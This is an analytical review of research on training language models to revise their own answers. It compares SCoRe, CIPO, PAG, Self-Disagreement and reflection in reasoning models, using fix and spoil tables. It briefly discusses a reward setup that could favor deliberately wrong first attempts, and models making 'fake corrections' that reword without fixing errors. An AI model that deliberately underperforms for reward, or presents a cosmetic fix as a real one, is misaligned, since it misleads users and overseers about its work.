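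Ren and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's direct effect on rewards, but GRPO's normalization should cancel that effect, just as it can cancel a progress bonus. The published procedure forms each group from revisions of a single attempt. If that attempt was right, a correct revision earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1 with the penalty or 0 without it, and the advantages are the same in both cases after normalization.

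The penalty can still affect training by changing the mix of replayed attempts. The program adjusts this mix toward an average reward of 0.8 on attempts that were right. To reach that average, the model must keep 90% of them right with the penalty, but only 80% without it. If the model keeps 85% right at the first adjustment, when there is no earlier average to compare, the average reward is 0.70 with the penalty, and the program raises the share of right attempts by 13%. Without the penalty, the average is 0.85, and the program cuts the share by 4%. The large loss in the ablation may therefore come from too little practice on right attempts. A run that kept the penalty but fixed the mix at the shares from the run without it would test this explanation.

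CIPO also improved correction itself. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests how well models critique and correct solutions, CIPO raised Qwen3-4B's correction score from 67.6% to 75.4%, while GRPO raised it to 70.7%. The model's critique scores after the two methods were almost the same, at 94.0% and 93.9%, so CIPO's advantage probably came from better repairs rather than better error detection. The improvement in correction carried over to symbolic problems (86.7% to 92.7%) but not to commonsense questions (49.1% to 48.7%).

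## Whether the trained models really revise

SCoRe raised Gemini's self-correction gain by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.2 points on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the first method to achieve significantly positive intrinsic self-correction. The improvement on MATH came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, while on HumanEval it came mostly from fixing more wrong answers.

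### What changed in the second attempts

The table gives the fixes and spoils as numbers of problems. Self-Refine is a prompting method in which the untrained model criticizes its own answer and then rewrites it.

| Benchmark | Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
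| | Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 16 | 21 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, 164 problems | Untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 13 | 8 | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| | Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 16 | 18 | 21.1% | 20.5% |
| | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 25 | 5 | 32.1% | 5.8% |

On MATH, SCoRe reduced the share of all problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one by 14.4 points, but raised the share where it corrected a wrong answer by only 1.2. The untrained model was an unusually weak starting point, because the instruction to look for an error led it to spoil 30% of its right answers. Self-Refine prevented most of that loss without any training, bringing the change in accuracy between attempts from −11.2 to −1.0 points. SCoRe's gain is 5.4 points higher than Self-Refine's, with 2.6 points from more corrections and 2.8 from fewer spoiled answers.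 Corrections therefore account for about half of the improvement over Self-Refine, compared with 8% of the 15.6-point improvement over the untrained model.

The HumanEval results are better evidence that SCoRe teaches a model to fix its wrong answers. Training raised the accuracy gain between the first and second attempts by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from extra fixes, and the fix rate nearly doubled. First attempts were slightly worse than before training, so the whole improvement in final accuracy came from the second attempt. The improvement also carried over from a different benchmark, since the model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was trained on MBPP.

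SCoRe's advantage over Pair-SFT, which trains a model to imitate constructed corrections, appears mainly when the models revise their own programs. The SCoRe model repaired 60.6% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, barely more than the Pair-SFT model did. But it fixed 25 of its own HumanEval programs, while the Pair-SFT model fixed 7 of its own.

Final accuracy matters more than the self-correction gain for anyone choosing a training method. On MATH, a model trained on single answers reached 61.8% with one attempt, and SCoRe reached 64.4% with two. SCoRe therefore solved 13 more problems out of 500, but it had to write every solution twice.

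### Chance, guessing and repair

On 500 MATH problems, the 4.4-point gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 7 points. The 12.2-point gain on HumanEval has a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval of roughly 6 to 18. Both gains are clearly above zero, unlike the differences of about two points in SCoRe's ablations. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

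The fix rates are less certain than the gains. On MATH, the rise from 9.7% to 14.5% is about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that SCoRe made Gemini better at repairing mathematics. But better first attempts probably left the model with mistakes that were harder to fix, in which case even an unchanged fix rate would be progress. The evidence is stronger on HumanEval, where the rise from 17.1% to 32.1% is about 2.2 standard errors. The fall in the spoil rate on MATH, from 30.0% to 2.3%, is far too large to be chance.

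A model could also show a positive gain by ignoring its first attempt and solving the problem again. If it solved the problem the same way both times, it would be as likely to turn a wrong answer right (a fix) as a right answer wrong (a spoil), and the two counts would be roughly equal. SCoRe's 29 fixes and 7 spoils on MATH do not fit this, because a split at least this uneven would then occur about three times in 10,000. Its 25 fixes and 5 spoils on HumanEval are about as unlikely.

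The imbalance does not prove that the model uses its first attempt. The second prompt could bring out a better way of solving problems regardless of the first answer. Kumar and colleagues noticed that SCoRe tends to show more steps in some calculations, which could raise accuracy even if the model ignores its first attempt. One test would be to replace the first attempt with a blank or with a solution to another problem. If the second attempt were just as accurate, the model would be solving the problem again instead of revising.

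Some published examples do look like revision. In one HumanEval task, the program has to count the even and odd digits of an integer. The first version turns the number into text and loops over its characters, so it fails on the minus sign of a negative number. The second version takes the absolute value first and leaves the rest unchanged. This fixes the bug, although an edit-distance measure would class the edit as trivial.

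Another example shows that a model can correct its answer through faulty reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest possible absolute value of the second coefficient of a polynomial with distinct integer roots. The first and last coefficients imply that the roots multiply to 33 or −33. The model's second attempt tries three sets of roots and correctly answers 14. The first set, −11, 1 and 3, is valid, but the second, −11, −3, −1, 1 and 3, multiplies to −99, and the third includes 5 and 7, which do not divide 33. The model then asserts that larger sets only give worse results. The outcome reward and the fix rate both count this attempt as a full success.

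### More attempts, and more samples

Writing an answer and then revising it takes about as much compute as writing two independent answers, so revision should improve accuracy more than a second independent attempt would. Kumar and colleagues tested this on MATH, using majority voting and a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 solutions and revised each one, voting raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

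This is among the strongest results for SCoRe. Self-taught models failed a similar test in Qu and colleagues' earlier work on RISE, where voting over successive attempts did worse than voting over independent ones. SCoRe's remaining 3.1-point advantage also suggests that it fixes some mistakes the model makes repeatedly. Voting already removes random slips, because independent solutions rarely repeat them, so revision that fixed only such slips would add little to a large vote.

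The comparison would favor SCoRe less if the independent solutions came from a model trained on single answers, since that model's first attempts were 1.8 points better. The budget also counts solutions rather than computing time, even though each revision requires the model to process its first attempt as well.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar advantage for PAG with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Voting over eight answers, each with one round of self-correction, beat voting over 64 independent answers. They report this as a fourfold reduction in outputs, counting the eight corrected answers as 16 solutions. But PAG also generates a verdict on each answer, and it revises only the answers it rejects, about 30% on MATH. Eight corrected answers therefore require eight initial answers, eight verdicts and two or three revisions, or roughly 18 outputs, which makes the reduction about 3.5-fold.

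Further rounds of revision add much less. When Kumar and colleagues gave their models ten attempts, the untrained model never improved on its first, and Pair-SFT did not improve after its second. SCoRe improved slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off.

If SCoRe kept fixing 14.5% of wrong answers and spoiling 2.3% of right ones in every round, its accuracy would rise from 64.4% on the second attempt to about 81% on the tenth. Its accuracy instead stayed close to 64.4%, so later revisions must fix a much smaller share of the remaining mistakes, spoil more right answers, or both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that after several revisions the model encounters responses unlike those it saw in training, which included only two attempts. Another possible explanation is that the first revision fixes the mistakes the model can detect and leaves those it cannot.

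Jiang and colleagues' experiments roughly test these explanations. They trained PAG with up to two, three or four attempts, then tested it with up to eight. Compared with training on two attempts, training on three raised accuracy at the eighth attempt by 0.3 points, and training on four raised it by 1.0. Training on longer exchanges therefore helps a little, but the model seems unable to find or fix most of its remaining mistakes.

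### SCoRe on open models

Jiang and colleagues' version of SCoRe was no more accurate after revision than plain two-attempt training on either of the smaller models. The two methods were almost level on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3-8B reached 35.2% on MATH with SCoRe and 35.4% with plain training. SCoRe's gain from revision on Llama was larger, 3.2 points compared with 2.1, but only because its first attempts were 1.3 points less accurate.

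SCoRe does slightly better with Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives accuracy on the first attempt and then on the second, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Benchmark | Plain two-attempt training | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.0% → 81.2% | 79.5% → 81.5% |
| MinervaMath | 35.3% → 35.4% | 36.7% → 37.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% → 17.3% | 13.1% → 16.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.9% → 13.8% | 10.0% → 14.0% |
| Average | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% |

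SCoRe has the larger gain from first to second attempt on all four benchmarks, which is some evidence that it makes revision more useful. Its average gain is 1.5 points larger, but about 1.0 of that comes from weaker first attempts and only 0.5 from better second ones. Almost all of its advantage in final accuracy comes from MinervaMath. The AIME competitions have just 30 problems each, so a 3.3-point difference there is one problem.

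This was also a limited test of SCoRe. Jiang and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with PPO, used a smaller progress bonus and applied no KL penalty. SCoRe's Stage I depends on such a penalty, and they do not explain what, if anything, took its place. If nothing did, their first stage was close to plain training on second attempts, and results similar to those of plain training would be unsurprising. However, their curves show that the answer change ratio fell less with their version of SCoRe than under plain training.

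After SCoRe training, Qwen2.5-1.5B recognized 14.3% of its right answers as right and 0.4% of its wrong answers as wrong. Poor judgment alone probably doesn't explain such low accuracy, because reversing every verdict would then make about 92% of them correct, better than PAG. It is more plausible that most responses contained no readable verdict. SCoRe teaches a model to follow its first solution with another, and the model may have done that when asked for a verdict.

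After SCoRe training, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognized 74.6% of its right answers and 15.2% of its wrong ones. Here too, without knowing what share of its verdicts were unreadable, we cannot tell whether SCoRe improves or harms a model's judgment. The fix and spoil rates are better evidence because they do not depend on the model stating a verdict. On MATH, SCoRe's Gemini model changed 2.3% of its right answers and at least 14.5% of its wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

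### Training a model to answer objections

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe as a comparison for their own method, Self-Disagreement. They followed the original more closely than Jiang and colleagues did, keeping both KL penalties and the progress bonus of α = 10. But they trained Qwen for only 250 steps and Gemma for 100, compared with 3,000 in the original MATH runs, and used only 476 questions that Qwen could solve between 5% and 60% of the time.

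Their description of the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns" is ambiguous. In standard terminology, no discounting means γ = 1, which with α = 10 would strongly favor wrong first attempts. More likely, they mean that each attempt earns only its own reward, as in the original method. Qwen's first answers improved slightly more than they did after accuracy-only training, which supports this reading.

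After SCoRe training, Gemma's first answers were about four percentage points less accurate on average than with the other methods, but the gap varied by benchmark. On SAT mathematics questions, first-answer accuracy was 66.7%, at least 15 points lower than with any other method, and it varied by about 11 points between runs. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, SCoRe's first answers were the most accurate. A consistent incentive to get the first answer wrong should have lowered accuracy more evenly, so unstable training is the better explanation.

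In Self-Disagreement, a model argues against its own answer, judges the objection and answers again. It writes the objection in a separate context, without seeing the reference answer, and must object to right answers as well as wrong ones. Training never rewards the objection, and it subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the model abandons a right answer or when it rejects a correct objection and gives a wrong final answer.

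Abbasloo and Cheng asked each model 327 questions and challenged its answers with objections from 17 challengers: 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the untrained model, and the model itself. They sorted the cases by who was right. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows the share of cases in each situation and how often the model's final answer was right.

| Situation | Untrained: share | Final answer right | SCoRe: share | Final answer right | Self-Disagreement: share | Final answer right |
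|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model right | 39.9% | 53.3% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 41.2% | 88.9% |
| Only the challenger right | 16.4% | 84.1% | 14.6% | 86.1% | 13.0% | 53.3% |
| Both right | 28.3% | 98.7% | 30.4% | 99.2% | 31.7% | 99.6% |
| Neither right | 15.4% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 4.3% |

The untrained model gave in to almost any objection. When a challenger wrongly disputed its correct answers, it kept only about half of them, and training with SCoRe did not change this.

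Final accuracy can rise because a model meets easier situations, having answered better at the start, or because it handles the same situations better. With π for the share of each situation and *r* for how often the model ends up right in it, the change in final accuracy splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\Delta A=\sum_m \Delta\pi_m\,r_m^{\text{untrained}}+\sum_m \pi_m^{\text{trained}}\,\Delta r_m$$

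Abbasloo and Cheng call the first sum *situations* and the second *skill*. For SCoRe on Qwen, situations added 0.85 points and skill subtracted 1.29. Most of that loss came from the first row of the table, where 40.4% of cases became 4.2 points less likely to end well. The 95% interval for the skill term, −2.41 to −0.16, is below zero, so SCoRe made Qwen slightly worse at handling challenges. On Gemma, the skill term was +0.17, indistinguishable from zero. Self-Disagreement's skill terms were +11.08 on Qwen and +14.83 on Gemma.

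The word "skill" somewhat overstates the result. On Qwen, Self-Disagreement gained 14.7 points by defending more right answers and lost 4.0 by accepting fewer correct objections. The first change counts for more partly because the test contains about three times as many cases in which only the model is right. A model that rejected more objections without getting better at judging them could therefore also score well.

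Abbasloo and Cheng checked this by giving every model the same first answers and objections, and averaging two rates, how often the model kept its answer when it should and how often it changed its answer when it should. Equal changes in opposite directions cancel out in this average. Self-Disagreement raised the average from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma, so it does improve judgment, though by much less on Qwen than the skill term suggests. SCoRe's averages were 68.9% for Qwen and 62.5% for Gemma. The 3.5-point rise on Gemma suggests a small improvement in judgment that the skill term does not show.

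Copying the first answer, which here means ignoring every challenger, remains a useful baseline. Compared with that baseline, exchanges with the challengers lowered Qwen's overall accuracy from 68.2% to 63.5% before training and from 70.8% to 63.1% after SCoRe. They raised it only after Self-Disagreement, from 72.9% to 75.8%.

A narrower measure is how often a model gives up a correct answer in response to its *own* objection. Untrained Qwen did so on 10.3% of all questions, and the SCoRe version on 12.2%. This 1.9-point difference is smaller than the 2.3-point variation between repeated tests of the untrained model. Self-Disagreement lowered the figure to 1.0%.

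### A test SCoRe did not train for

SCoRe's training contains no arguments against the model's answer, while Self-Disagreement's training uses almost the same format as the test. A poor result for SCoRe shows that its training does not transfer to tests with such arguments, but it does not show that the model cannot revise its own work.

The unfamiliar wording of the test probably does not explain the result. Abbasloo and Cheng repeated the test without asking for a ruling on the objection. On Qwen, the untrained model and the models trained without challenges gave up right answers 6.6 to 7.3 points more often. On Gemma, no model improved by more than the variation between its training runs.

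Their results on nine public benchmarks are more favorable to SCoRe. The table gives average accuracy before and after each model met its own objection:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| Accuracy of single answers | 54.1% → 50.1% | 37.0% → 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

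Models trained with SCoRe lost much less accuracy after the objection than models trained on single answers, especially with Gemma. Practice at second attempts may therefore help a model handle its own objections. But the benefit largely disappeared when outside models wrote the objections and every model started from the same first answer. With objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen's final accuracy was 52.3% untrained and 51.6% after SCoRe. So part of SCoRe's advantage on the benchmarks may come from the models writing better objections rather than judging them better.

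Self-Disagreement also helps mainly by teaching the model to defend right answers, not to repair wrong ones. After arguing with itself, the trained Qwen model was only 0.3 points more accurate than on its first answer, and the trained Gemma model only 0.9 points. When both sides of an argument were wrong, the trained Qwen model found the right answer in only 4.3% of cases.

Neither version of SCoRe therefore settles whether the original result holds on other models. Jiang and colleagues measured second attempts but may have left out the first-attempt constraint. Abbasloo and Cheng kept the constraint but did not report accuracy on SCoRe's own second attempts. Running their trained models with SCoRe's original instruction, and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong, would provide the missing measurement without further training.

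### Reflection inside one long response

Reasoning models now often reach an answer, check it and sometimes reach another within a single long response. They do this without being asked for a second attempt, but the question remains whether the checking changes anything.

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another model to mark every line that states a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

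This looks like behavior collapse, but the 2% is a share of all reflections, including those that follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. Another of their experiments allows a fairer estimate. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated its first answer, then compared these shortened responses with its full ones. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the improvement divided by the share of answers that were wrong when the model stopped early.

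| Benchmark | Stopped at first answer | Full response | Net share of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

By this measure, reflection corrected about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's mistakes on average and more than half of those on MATH, after subtracting the correct answers it made wrong. SCoRe's figure on MATH is 11%, but for a different model with many more mistakes to fix. The Qwen estimates may be too high, because the detector sometimes stops the model at a line that only looks like an answer. Even so, rare corrections can matter a lot when few mistakes remain.

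Kang and colleagues also found that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that could detect its likely errors would reflect more on the hard problems.

Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer in these responses, as it does in plain two-attempt training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. First answers had fewer mistakes after training, so a roughly constant contribution means reflection corrected a somewhat larger share of them.

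Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind PAG, reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *FoE*. They compared the first complete solution in a response with the later ones, for five models on two benchmarks, leaving out cases where both were right. Later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of the remaining cases, and a wrong answer with a right one in 0.9% to 7.1%. They treat 21.2% as the chance that later solutions mislead the model away from a right answer, but the true chance is lower because they left out the cases where the answer stayed right. The fix rate can still be calculated from their figures and ranges from about 1% to 8%.

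Spoils outnumbered fixes for every model on both benchmarks, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. The conflict is clearest for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where spoils outnumbered fixes by about three to one, yet Kang and colleagues found that cutting off the model's later solutions lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points. Both results could be true if the model tries a worse solution and then returns to its first answer before finishing. Kang and colleagues compare the model's first answer with its final answer, which is the comparison that matters to a user.

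Reflection required by a prompt can have even less substance. *ReFlect* (2026) reports a pilot with 60 problems per model in which structured self-checks changed a Qwen model's answer once, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama-3.3-70B's. On two of the six task types, every check Qwen wrote was boilerplate, such as a statement that it had found no contradictions. The sample is small enough that a model with a true rate of change of about 5% could still show no changes in 60 runs.

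Jiang, Dong and colleagues also tested how Qwen3-8B responds when a mistake is pointed out. They inserted a remark pointing to an error from early in the response and classified what followed. A *true correction* fixes the error, while a *fake correction* changes the wording but continues with the same faulty reasoning. When the remark came during the first solution, 67.1% of responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. When it came during later solutions, 64.2% were fake and in another 31.1% the model denied or ignored the error, leaving fewer than 5% true corrections. The errors all came from early in the response, so by the later solutions the model had also written much more text that relied on them. The longer a model has reasoned from a mistake, the less likely it seems to correct it, even when the mistake is pointed out.
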